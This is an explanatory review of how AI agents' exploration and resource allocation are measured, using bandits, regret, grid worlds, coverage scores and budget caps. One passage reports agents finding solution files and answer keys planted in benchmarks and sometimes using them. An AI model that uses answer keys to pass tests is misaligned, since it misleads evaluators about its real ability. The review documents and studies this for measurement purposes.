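# Self-directed exploration and resource allocation in AI agents, and how they are measured

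## What exploration and resource allocation mean for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, where it observes something, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. On a long task, it has to find out things nobody has told it, with a limited supply of money, time or computation. Self-directed exploration is the agent's ability to find these things out while deciding for itself what to investigate and when to stop. Resource allocation is its ability to divide the limited supply among competing uses. Researchers measure both abilities by putting an agent into an environment, such as a game, a computer shell or a simulated business, and scoring what it does.

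### The loop, the harness and the budget

Suppose an agent has one day and $200 to repair a codebase it has never seen. The program crashes, some of its tests fail, and the documentation is years out of date. At step t the agent has an observation oₜ, such as an error message, and picks an action aₜ, such as opening a file or changing a line. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes this choice as aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g). The agent's policy π gives the probability of each possible action, based on the goal g and the history Hₜ of what the agent has seen and done so far. The full record of a run is called a trajectory.

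A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompt, executes the commands, returns the output and stops the run at a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". The harness can greatly affect the score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, reports that the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game with no added harness and 97.1% with a specially built one. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the added harness. Papers also use different terms. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) use "harness" for the software that sets up the environment and grades the result, and "scaffold" for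 the software that runs the loop of commands and outputs.

The budget is the limit the tester puts on the run. In the example it is a day and $200, but it could also be a number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tool calls or steps.

### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means acting to learn about the environment, while exploitation means acting on what one already knows to reach the goal. A common example is a person who has moved to a new city, found a restaurant they like, and must choose each evening between going back and trying another. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, a study of human decision-making, explains that people need to do both, because they must explore to learn which options are good and then exploit that knowledge to benefit from it.

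Both extremes occur in software repair. An agent that reads one error message, recognises a familiar pattern and patches the code at once is acting on prior knowledge before it knows enough about the environment, which Ye and colleagues call premature exploitation. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Its experiments included a running count of commands used, because without it agents "tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing".

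A single action often serves both purposes. For example, running the test suite after a change checks the repair and also gives the agent information about the program. The distinction depends on the agent's purpose, which a tester cannot observe directly, so every measure of exploration relies on inferring it from the trajectory or from what the agent can do afterwards.

### Four decisions

"Self-directed" is vague unless we specify which decisions the agent makes. At least four decisions are involved, and either the agent or the tester can make each one.

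| Decision | The tester keeps it | The agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Make these twelve failing tests pass" | "Get this program into working order" |
| The probes (actions taken to see how the environment responds) | A list of files to read and commands to run | The agent picks what to look at |
| The moment to stop | The harness runs a set number of steps | The agent submits when it judges the work done |
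| The division of the budget | A separate allowance for each bug | One sum for all the bugs |

An evaluation measures self-direction only in the decisions it leaves to the agent. If the tester sets a fixed budget for each bug, even a perfect result is no evidence that the agent can divide $200 among twelve bugs.

Some decisions that appear to be the agent's are made by the harness. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real code repositories, has a capped tier that allows 50 model calls and $2.00 per attempt. *Scrouting* (2026), whose experimenters inspected the official code, reports that no prompt mentions the cap and that the harness submits whatever changes exist when the cap is reached. An agent in that tier therefore cannot plan around the cap, though it may spend little out of habit.

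Enforcing a budget and disclosing it are thus separate choices, and Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested them separately on 136 small program-repair tasks. Their agent succeeded in 73.5% of runs without a tight cap and 53.5% under an undisclosed cap of 1,532 tokens. Success was 57.9% when the prompt stated the budget and 60.7% when it instead contained an unrelated sentence of the same length, a difference that chance could explain. The unrelated sentence alone raised success by 7.2 points over the undisclosed cap, so comparing a prompt only with an empty one can be misleading. The command counter reportedly helped agents, but those agents were free to roam a repository. The agent that Nabi and colleagues tested ran on a small open model and submitted one complete program per turn, so it had few ways to divide its budget. The counter's benefit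 was also reported only in a remark about the set-up, without a controlled comparison. It remains unclear from this evidence whether disclosure helps a strong agent on a long task.

### Hard cases

An agent's exploration is self-directed only if what it observes changes what it does next. An agent that issues random commands until it has opened every file in a codebase achieves full coverage, but its exploration is not self-directed, because nothing it sees affects which command it issues next. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. A curious agent studying a new material would hold competing hypotheses, predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, and run the experiment it would learn the most from. Random exploration is still useful in some cases. *State2State* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately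 collects game and software states with a random policy, because a language model's habits might steer it toward states that resemble human tasks.

Amayuelas and colleagues go further than this. They hold that current language-model agents in general explore only stochastically, because the model's weights don't change during a run, and they require that what the agent learns must outlast its context window (the text it can take into account at once). A tester who sees only behaviour usually cannot check this requirement, because it concerns how the system is built. Amayuelas and colleagues also concede that computation within the context might do some of the updating they want. A weaker criterion is enough for measurement, namely that the agent would have chosen a different next probe if the last one had given a different result. A tester can check this by replaying a run up to that point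 and changing the result. A random walker is also a useful baseline, because an agent that covers no more than chance would has shown little skill. Coverage above chance may still be of little use if the agent visits the wrong places, so *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tracks the share of visited states that lie on at least one successful path.

Suppose a senior engineer gives the agent a list of forty files to read in order. The agent may learn a great deal, but the engineer did the exploring. Something similar happens in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A program generates a compact set of text-game tasks whose solutions together pass through every reachable room and object, and the agent's route largely follows that plan. Psychologists use a yoked control to isolate what choosing contributes. In *An In Vivo Study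 of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses*, some students chose their next practice problem, and each had a matched partner who received the same problems in the same order without choosing. A similar test for agents could give a second copy the first copy's probes and results. Since both copies have the same information, any difference in what they learn comes from choosing. Testing whether the choices were good requires another comparison, with probes that someone else selected.

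An agent can also succeed without finding anything out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, tested on a benchmark of repairs to public code, could each reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem for certain tasks. In another case, GPT-5.2 recalled from a later release of the software a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement never properly specified. Such an agent would seem to understand an unfamiliar codebase quickly because it already knew the code. Prior knowledge is not a fault in an agent meant for practical use, but a test of exploration has to separate it from what the agent learned during the run. Moving to a newer benchmark may help only for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and found far less contamination there, but later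 reported that pass rates on its public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The last case is an agent that explores and finds useful information but does not use it. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three benchmarks and recorded how often agents found them and how often they interacted with them. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution in 97.54% of runs, but called the command in 0.53%. On the codebase-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, agents discovered the solution file in 53.4% to 98.2% of runs, depending on the model, and interacted with it in 5.9% to 17.4%. A well-behaved agent might leave an answer key alone, and the counts by themselves cannot rule that out. Still, they show that finding information and using it need separate scores.

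### Exploring with no task, and exploring to find the goal

Published work uses "exploration" for two different activities. Ye and colleagues define autonomous exploration as gathering information "independently of any specific task goal". They place an agent in a simulated household, science laboratory or crafting game, give it no task, and let it act for up to 100 steps, though it can stop sooner. Their score, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of prepared facts about the environment that the agent discovers. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the agent has a goal from the start but must work out what it is. The prompt includes "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions the agent needs.

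For the codebase, this is the difference between asking an agent to look around before giving it a task and asking it to make the code work without defining what working means. An agent that opens every file does well if the tester counts discoveries but badly if the tester counts actions, because most of those files had no bearing on the repair. Poor task-free exploration can also hurt later performance. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted a task. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its average success rate by 8.6 points, while notes from Qwen3-4B's own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

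### Opportunity cost, and what counts as spending

Suppose the agent has $60 left and three bugs to fix. It estimates that bug A would cost $40 to attempt, with a 50% chance of success, bug B $20 with an 80% chance, and bug C $30 with a 70% chance. Attempting A and B would cost $60 and yield 1.3 expected repairs, while attempting B and C would cost $50 and yield 1.5. If the agent attempts A, it can no longer afford to attempt C, and that lost attempt is the opportunity cost of choosing A. Resource allocation means managing these opportunity costs, which arise because whatever the agent spends on one subtask is unavailable for the others.

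A test of allocation therefore needs several tasks that compete for a shared budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *R³-Bench* that a benchmark with a separate budget for each problem does not test allocation, since the model can use its full allowance every time. When they gave models one budget for six problems, the models missed problems they had solved in isolation.

Exploration draws on the same budget. In the example, $10 of reading might reveal that A and C have a common cause, which would change the calculation. An agent that plans to attempt B and C can afford that reading, but one that plans to attempt A and B cannot, because those two attempts take the whole $60. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies this overlap in a simulated laboratory. The agent has a fixed number of noisy measurements to divide between new candidates and repeat tests of promising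 ones, so deciding what to investigate also decides how the budget is spent. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on repeats, and another relied too readily on single readings in one of the simulated problem sets.

The tester also decides which resources count toward the budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, separate the internal budget, the computation used by the agent's own reasoning (chiefly tokens), from the external budget, the money, time or stock that its actions commit. The internal budget is one running total with one cap, while the external budget can have several interacting dimensions, each with its own limit. In their warehouse simulation, for example, holding more stock raises revenue but takes up storage space. For the repair agent, tokens used to reason about an error are internal, and the rent on a test server is external. If one $200 account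 pays for both, the more the agent spends on reasoning, the less it has left for testing.

Evaluations differ widely in which resources they count. In the programming arena of *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), every token, local test and elapsed second uses up credits from a single budget. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves in the game, not reasoning. An agent that reasons at great length before each move would look economical in *ARC-AGI-3* but could run out of credits in the arena.

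### Why a success rate shows neither ability

Two agents each repair eight of the twelve bugs, so their success rates are identical. One investigates the program and spends its money where it will do the most good. The other remembers five of the fixes, repairs three easy bugs, and spends $120 on a bug it never solves.

Liu and colleagues measured how much task success and knowledge can differ by having agents complete tasks in a text game and then quizzing them about it. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34.38% of the tasks but answered 58.55% of the questions correctly. Some of this reversal may come from the marking. If an agent never reached a room, the correct answer to a question about it becomes "not answerable", and an agent that fails most of its tasks has probably seen less. Even allowing for this, an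 agent's task score would not be enough to predict its quiz score.

Success rates are also a weak guide to how well a model budgets. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often a model completes its tasks and how well it estimates the budget it still needs. Failures under a budget cap are hard to interpret because, as Nabi and colleagues observe, a run that failed after spending little looks the same as one that the cap stopped before it reached a solution. Faulty grading may also be the cause of a failure. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

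Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes the common practice of giving an agent a large codebase and a time limit, then counting the tests that pass. If the count drops, the agent may have misread an ambiguous prompt, submitted without running the tests, or invented a command option. The count can't distinguish these causes, but the trajectory usually would. To judge exploration from a trajectory, the tester also needs a way to tell a wasted probe from a sensible one that found nothing.

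## Testing exploration where wrong moves can be identified

A tester can distinguish a wasted exploratory move from a sensible one that found nothing only by knowing what a good explorer would have done at that point. This is possible in small artificial environments, where the tester has set every payoff and placed every object. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, whose average payoffs it does not know, and after each choice sees only the payoff from the option it chose.

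### Regret

Suppose the repair agent can hand each of 100 bugs to one of two debugging tools. Tool A finds the cause 60% of the time and tool B 50% of the time, but the agent has never used either. The best strategy is to use A for every bug. Regret is the reward the agent loses by doing anything else. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which presents a method for making language models explore more, writes it as R_T = Tμ* − E[Σ μ(aₜ)], where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the option the agent chose in round t.

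Now suppose the agent tries each tool once and from then on uses whichever has the better record. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails its trial while B succeeds. A's record is then 0%, and B's first success keeps its record above 0%, so the agent uses B for all the remaining bugs. Over 100 bugs, it uses B 99 times and loses an expected 0.1 successes each time, so its regret is 9.9. With 1,000 bugs, its regret would be 99.9. The agent never corrects the mistake because it has stopped collecting the evidence that would reveal it. Even an agent that tried each tool 20 times before committing would still settle on B about one time in four.

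Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) is a standard algorithm that avoids this trap by favouring options it has rarely tried. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of UCB as a baseline. In this version, an option's score is its observed success rate plus √(ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option. If by round 10 tool A has failed its only trial and tool B has succeeded in four of eight, A scores 0 + √(ln 10 / 1) ≈ 1.52 and B scores 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 8) ≈ 1.04. The algorithm therefore tries A again.

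### Language models as bandit players

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, on bandit problems. In the main test, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 presses. The study used 32 prompt designs, which combined five two-way choices. The prompt described buttons or advertisements, used neutral wording or hinted that exploring matters, and showed past results as a raw list or as a tally for each option. It asked for one option or for a probability for each, and it invited written reasoning or forbade it.

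Total reward was too noisy to separate good explorers from bad ones over 100 rounds. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, yet in half of its ten runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. UCB had one in 2% of runs, and a greedy algorithm that always takes the option with the best record had one in 48%. They also looked for the opposite fault, a uniform-like failure, in which the model keeps pressing every button about equally often instead of acting on what it has learned. They measured this by how often the model pressed its least-used button. The effect of suffix failures on reward became visible when they ran the plain prompt for 500 rounds. More than 60% of those runs had a suffix failure, and GPT-4 earned much less reward than the standard algorithms.

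GPT-4 with the hint, the tally and written reasoning was the only combination of model and prompt that avoided both failures. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures 3% of the time, compared with 12% when a raw list replaced the tally.

Later work suggests that models did badly partly because they misread the evidence. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished history of a five-option bandit and asked only which option had done best so far. GPT-5-mini answered every puzzle correctly from the raw list. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did badly, and tended to do worse as the list grew longer and the top two options came closer together. A model that cannot tell which option is ahead will look like a poor explorer in the full test, however inclined it is to explore. The models still did worse than a simple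 linear regression in larger puzzles, where the best option depends on numbers or a scene that changes each round.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a single game to measure separately how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some may be blocked, and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so their only value is information. Guiomar and colleagues calculate how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the results of the player's presses. The sampling loss is how far this falls below the best possible strategy, and the inference loss is how much further the player's own answers fall. Extended reasoning cut the models' inference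 loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. A newer model's better bandit score may therefore come more from better conclusions than from better exploration.

The names of a bandit's options can also decide the result. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied the names of three options and reported regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.16. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Gemini's regret rose to 0.27 and Qwen's to 0.79. Each option's payoff was constant in these runs, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. Matching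 UCB is therefore less impressive than it would be with random payoffs, and Qwen's failure is more striking. Tests of exploration should use meaningless names and reshuffle them between runs.

### Feature World and Alchemy

Pressing a button in a bandit does not change what the button does next time. On a long task, an agent's actions affect what happens next, and what it learns early should help it later. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024; published version 2025), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues tested models with and without this complication.

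Sawyer and colleagues' simpler environment, Feature World, presents objects that differ in properties such as colour and shape. One hidden property, or a pair, determines which objects give a reward. An efficient agent picks the object whose result will rule out the most possibilities. The researchers set the step limit at the most steps an optimal strategy could need, so an agent that wastes steps may run out. When one property decided the reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models matched or nearly matched the optimal strategy. When a pair of properties decided it, most models fell well short, and ChatGPT-4o did no better than random choice once there were more than seven colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal throughout.

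In Alchemy, a harder test, the agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and drops them into a cauldron to score. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and stays the same for ten trials, so experiments in the early trials should raise the score in later ones. Without help, none of the four models improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. When Sawyer and colleagues had the models write a summary after each trial, all but o4-mini improved. The researchers also changed the chemistry without warning halfway through a run of twenty trials. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered if they had summaries and some background information, but their scores collapsed without them.

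With only ten episodes per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. An agent can also explore well without its score rising across trials. Gemini 2.5 failed to improve mainly because it had already learned enough in the first trial to do well. Scores in Alchemy are a share of what an oracle, a player that knows the chemistry from the start, would score. An agent may score lower than the oracle because it never worked out the chemistry, or because it did and then played badly.

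### Scoring exploration alone

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes by calculating, after each episode, the highest reward that anyone could collect using only what the agent has seen so far. The exploration gap is the difference between the best possible reward and this figure, and it can only come from missing information. The exploitation gap is the difference between this figure and what the agent collected. The two gaps add up to the regret.

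In their worked example, the best possible reward is 15. The agent first collects 9, the most its knowledge allows, so its regret of 6 consists entirely of exploration gap. In the next episode it takes an unfamiliar route and collects only 3, but it discovers a path that would let a perfect player collect 12. Judged by reward alone, the agent has got worse, since its regret has doubled to 12, but its exploration gap has halved to 3.

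Grams and colleagues applied this to Treasure Rooms, a grid of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points, of which the agent may collect three per episode. They told the agents to explore, so a large exploitation gap did not count against them. A random walker collected an average of 3.13 points, far less than any capable model, but a perfect player could have used its findings to collect 14.18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected 13.08 points, but a perfect player using its findings could have collected only 15.03. Gemini 1.5 Pro collected fewer points (9.91), but a perfect player could have collected more with its findings (16.09). By the last episode, only three of the eleven models had a smaller exploration gap than the random walker: Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are old, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

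The method needs an algorithm that can find the best use of any set of findings, which is feasible for a small map with fixed rewards but intractable for most real tasks. When Grams and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B in place of the perfect player, the estimates became unreliable because Llama also had trouble using information. AllocBench, which tests when an agent should use more resources now to save resources later, also compares an agent with an optimum.

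### Judging single moves on a grid

A gap measured at the end of an episode does not show which moves caused it. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge each move separately and try to flag only those that no reasonable strategy would include.

The agent walks around a grid one cell at a time, looking for tasks. Entering a cell reveals which directions are open and whether the cell holds a task. The tasks form a hidden graph of dependencies, so the agent may have to complete task D7UX before it can complete task 9J7T. Finding a task reveals the names of the tasks directly before and after it in the graph, but not their locations. The names are random strings, so the model can't guess the order from their meaning. The agent succeeds if it completes the final goal within three times as many steps as the map has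 open cells.

Which moves are sensible depends on whether any task is ready and whether there are any frontier cells, which gives four cases. A task is ready if the agent has found it and has since met its prerequisites, but has not gone back to complete it. A frontier cell is one that the agent has not yet entered but that borders a cell it has visited.

| Situation | Sensible destinations | The agent must | An error counts against |
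|---|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Frontier cells | Explore | Exploration |
| The final goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploit | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready and no frontier cells remain | Cells of ready tasks | Exploit | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready and frontier cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Do either | Both |

A move that completes a ready task or enters a frontier cell counts as progress and is never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. A step towards the destination is always correct if there is only one, but this check is too weak when there are several, because an agent could pace between two of them forever and every step would bring it closer to one of them.

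For that situation Park and colleagues add a stale score, S = c + e + n, which they calculate over the moves since the agent last made progress. A move that raises S is an error. The term c is the cyclomatic number from graph theory, which counts the independent loops in the route. It equals the number of different links between cells that the agent has walked, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus one. The term e counts each time the agent walks a link after the second, and n counts each visit to a cell after the second.

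Suppose the agent walks around a square of four cells that it already knows, with frontier cells some way off on every side.

| Move | The agent is now at | Links walked | Cells visited | c | S | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Top right | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Top left | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Bottom left | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

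The fourth move adds a link but no new cell, so c rises from 0 to 1 and the move counts as an error. If the agent goes round again, the next three moves incur no penalty because the loop is no longer new. The eighth move brings it to the bottom-left cell for the third time, so n rises and the move counts as a second error. From the third lap on, every move is an error. The scoring is deliberately lenient because a good explorer often has to look into a dead end and walk back out. Doing so uses each link twice and incurs no penalty.

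Park and colleagues ran 13 models on these maps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so success rates can't rank stronger models, at least on maps of these sizes. But in the second half of a run, Gemini kept entering new cells, while Claude tended to head straight for known tasks. Across the models, success rates correlated closely with the logarithm of the exploration error rate (R² = 0.947, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and hardly at all with the logarithm of the exploitation error rate (R² = 0.006).

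Much of this contrast probably comes from the design of the maps. An agent cannot complete a task it has not found, so poor exploration leads to failure however well the agent uses what it knows, and Park and colleagues note that the result fits the structure of the task. Exploitation errors only waste steps, and the step limit leaves a fair number to spare. An agent that finds little may also have a low exploitation error rate, since few tasks become ready for it to neglect. Failure may also add exploration errors, because a successful run stops at the goal while a failing one continues to the limit and makes more of them along the way. The rule may also miss some exploitation errors. If its conditions apply in the order Park and colleagues list them, a step into a new cell is never an error, even when the goal is ready and the agent is walking away from it.

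The R² of 0.006 is therefore weak evidence that exploitation matters little on other tasks. A fairer comparison would include maps where the agent knows every location from the start and has barely enough steps to visit them in the right order. Park and colleagues did test GPT-4.1 on maps that demanded different amounts of exploration. Its exploration errors rose with the demand for exploration, but its exploitation errors were less clearly related to the demand for exploitation. They also caution that the error rates depend on the path an agent takes, so the rates are better suited to describing an agent's behaviour than to ranking agents.

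Park and colleagues changed the harness to add a summary to each prompt, listing the visited cells, the frontier cells, the tasks found and the tasks now ready. This had a large effect, even though the summary contained only information from observations the agent had already received.

| Model | Harness | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Plain | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
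| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | With summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | With summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Since the summary contained no new information, these two models seem to have made most of their exploration errors because they lost track of where they had been. Tallies helped GPT-4 with bandits in a similar way, and summaries helped most models in Alchemy. An exploration score therefore depends heavily on the records the harness keeps, which testers should report.

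### Whether agents explore one another

An agent working in a team has to find out which other agents to rely on, which is a bandit problem with those agents as the options. Choi and colleagues first tested a case where the researchers know which choice is right. An agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly favoured the better peer while still trying the other. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly all the questions to one peer, and in many runs it was the worse one.

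This test is hard because 50 questions are too few to reliably tell a peer that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, and always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers on average. Committing early is still a fault, because it also happened when Choi and colleagues widened the difference. Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time.

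Groups of agents then consulted one another on benchmark questions. In a group of four on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. GPT-5 explored very little, but its choice was not necessarily bad, since the other two peers were also small models and Qwen may have been the best of the three. The evidence of poor choices is stronger on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining facts from two passages. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, only two of the ten passages were useful, and the agents holding them changed from question to question. Agents prompted to balance exploration and exploitation when choosing peers had higher regret than agents that chose at random.

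Choi and colleagues returned to the two-peer test to find out whether the models lacked the strategy or the ability to carry it out. They used Qwen2.5-7B and peers with success rates of 60% and 40%. Without help, the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in 50.0% of runs. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this share to 23.3%. When a calculator supplied the UCB scores and the model only had to choose, the share fell to zero, and the model's regret was 9.9, compared with 9.8 for the algorithm alone.

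## Measuring what an agent discovers and whether it uses it

A tester can grade single moves only in a small environment with known payoffs. In a larger one, the tester may still know what there is to find. For example, the program that runs a simulated house records every room, object and locked drawer. The tester can then count an agent's discoveries and check separately whether the agent uses them.

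### Counting discoveries

Ye and colleagues calculate Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) from a list of facts that a competent explorer should find, called checkpoints. After up to 100 steps with no task, an agent's score is

ECC = (1/M) Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ],

where M is the number of checkpoints and 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] equals 1 if the trajectory τ shows that the agent found checkpoint cᵢ, and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds 13 of 20 facts scores 65%.

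A program draws up the list by going through the states an agent could reach in the game and extracting locations, objects and affordances, which are actions an object allows, such as opening a drawer. It then removes duplicates and applies a relevance filter. Ye and colleagues do not explain how the filter works, but they describe the objects listed for the household environment as the task-relevant ones. The score may therefore depend on the benchmark's tasks more than the phrase "task-free exploration" suggests. An agent automatically gets credit for a location when it receives the location's description, for an object when it sees the object after an interaction or examination, and for an affordance when it carries out the action successfully.

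Coverage gives credit for any text shown to the agent, whether or not the agent took it in. Finding a spare pillow can count as much as discovering that drawers must be opened to see their contents. Failed actions seem to earn nothing, although they are often informative. In one published run, an agent holding a book tried to pick up a laptop, failed, and so learned that it could carry only one object. The prompt also tells the agent to "fully understand the environment" and to try different actions, so ECC measures how well an agent explores when told to, rather than how readily it explores on its own.

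The measure also requires a complete list of what there is to find, which most real software lacks. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, a benchmark set in a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, instead counts the interface functions an agent discovers and scales the count relative to human explorers.

Ye and colleagues tested seven explorers, and the table gives averages over their three environments.

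| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task success | 31.1 | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task success | 9.3 | 12.6% |

Stopping early explains only part of the difference. In the science laboratory, Llama used 97.5 steps on average and found 33.7% of the checkpoints, while Claude used 97.8 and found 89.3%. The weaker models often repeated the same few actions.

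### Passing the notes to another agent

Ye and colleagues tested how useful each explorer's discoveries were by giving its notes to Qwen3-4B, a weak model. Because the same model does the tasks each time, any difference from its success rate without notes should come from the notes.

Only notes from the two strongest explorers, Claude and GPT-4.1, helped the fixed model, and the average gain from GPT-4.1's notes (2.0 points) was about a quarter of the gain from Claude's. Notes from the other five explorers lowered the fixed model's score in all three environments. These fifteen drops are not conclusive, because they were only between 0.2 and 3.4 points and all the explorers share one no-notes baseline per environment. A baseline that was high by chance would make all five explorers' notes look harmful. The results for Qwen2.5-7B may not come from the fixed model, because its three changes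 are identical to those from a separate test in which Qwen2.5-7B carried out the tasks itself.

Varying the number of exploration steps in the household environment gives better evidence that shallow exploration can do harm. When explorers had only 10 steps, Qwen3-4B did worse with their notes, whether the explorer had been trained on tasks or trained to explore. Ye and colleagues attribute this to noisy or incomplete information. In one of their examples, a task-trained explorer quit after a single step and still wrote a description of the environment, which contained only generalities about households and none of the commands it had tried. A well-informed agent finished one task in seven steps. An agent given a summary like this spent 100 steps on the same task, and ended by repeatedly trying to cool a mug with the fridge while standing somewhere else.

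The examples illustrate the problem but don't isolate its cause, because they compare different agents as well as different notes. The weaker model may treat guesses as findings, or any extra text may distract it. Nabi and colleagues found that even an unrelated sentence can change a success rate by several points. Giving the model irrelevant notes of the same length would help separate these explanations.

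A poor result can also come from bad note-taking. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used 56 small game worlds to compare a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of the full history's value, depending on the model. Most of the loss occurred because each note was based on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, they recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. An explorer that writes one summary of its own run should lose less. A tester can check this by using the checkpoint list to count how many of the explorer's discoveries appear in its summary.

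### How training changes exploration

Reinforcement learning on task success made both Qwen models explore less. Coverage fell by about ten points for each, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 50 steps to nine. Some of this drop may be due to confusion about what to do without a task, as with the explorer that quit after one step. Such confusion would be a narrower problem than losing the ability to explore.

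However, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, found a similar pattern while agents were working on tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store, and counted how often it moved to the next page, went back, or returned to the home page. These moves made up none of its actions after training on expert demonstrations alone, and 0.11% to 1.04% when the training also included reinforcement learning or corrections. Searching and opening a product also provide information, so the count understates exploration. But runs averaged fewer than five actions in total, so the agent had few chances to compare products.

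Guan and colleagues propose two causes. Expert demonstrations go straight to the right product, so a model that imitates them never learns to explore. Reinforcement learning then cannot correct this, because it strengthens actions that turn out well when the model tries them, and this model almost never tries exploratory ones.

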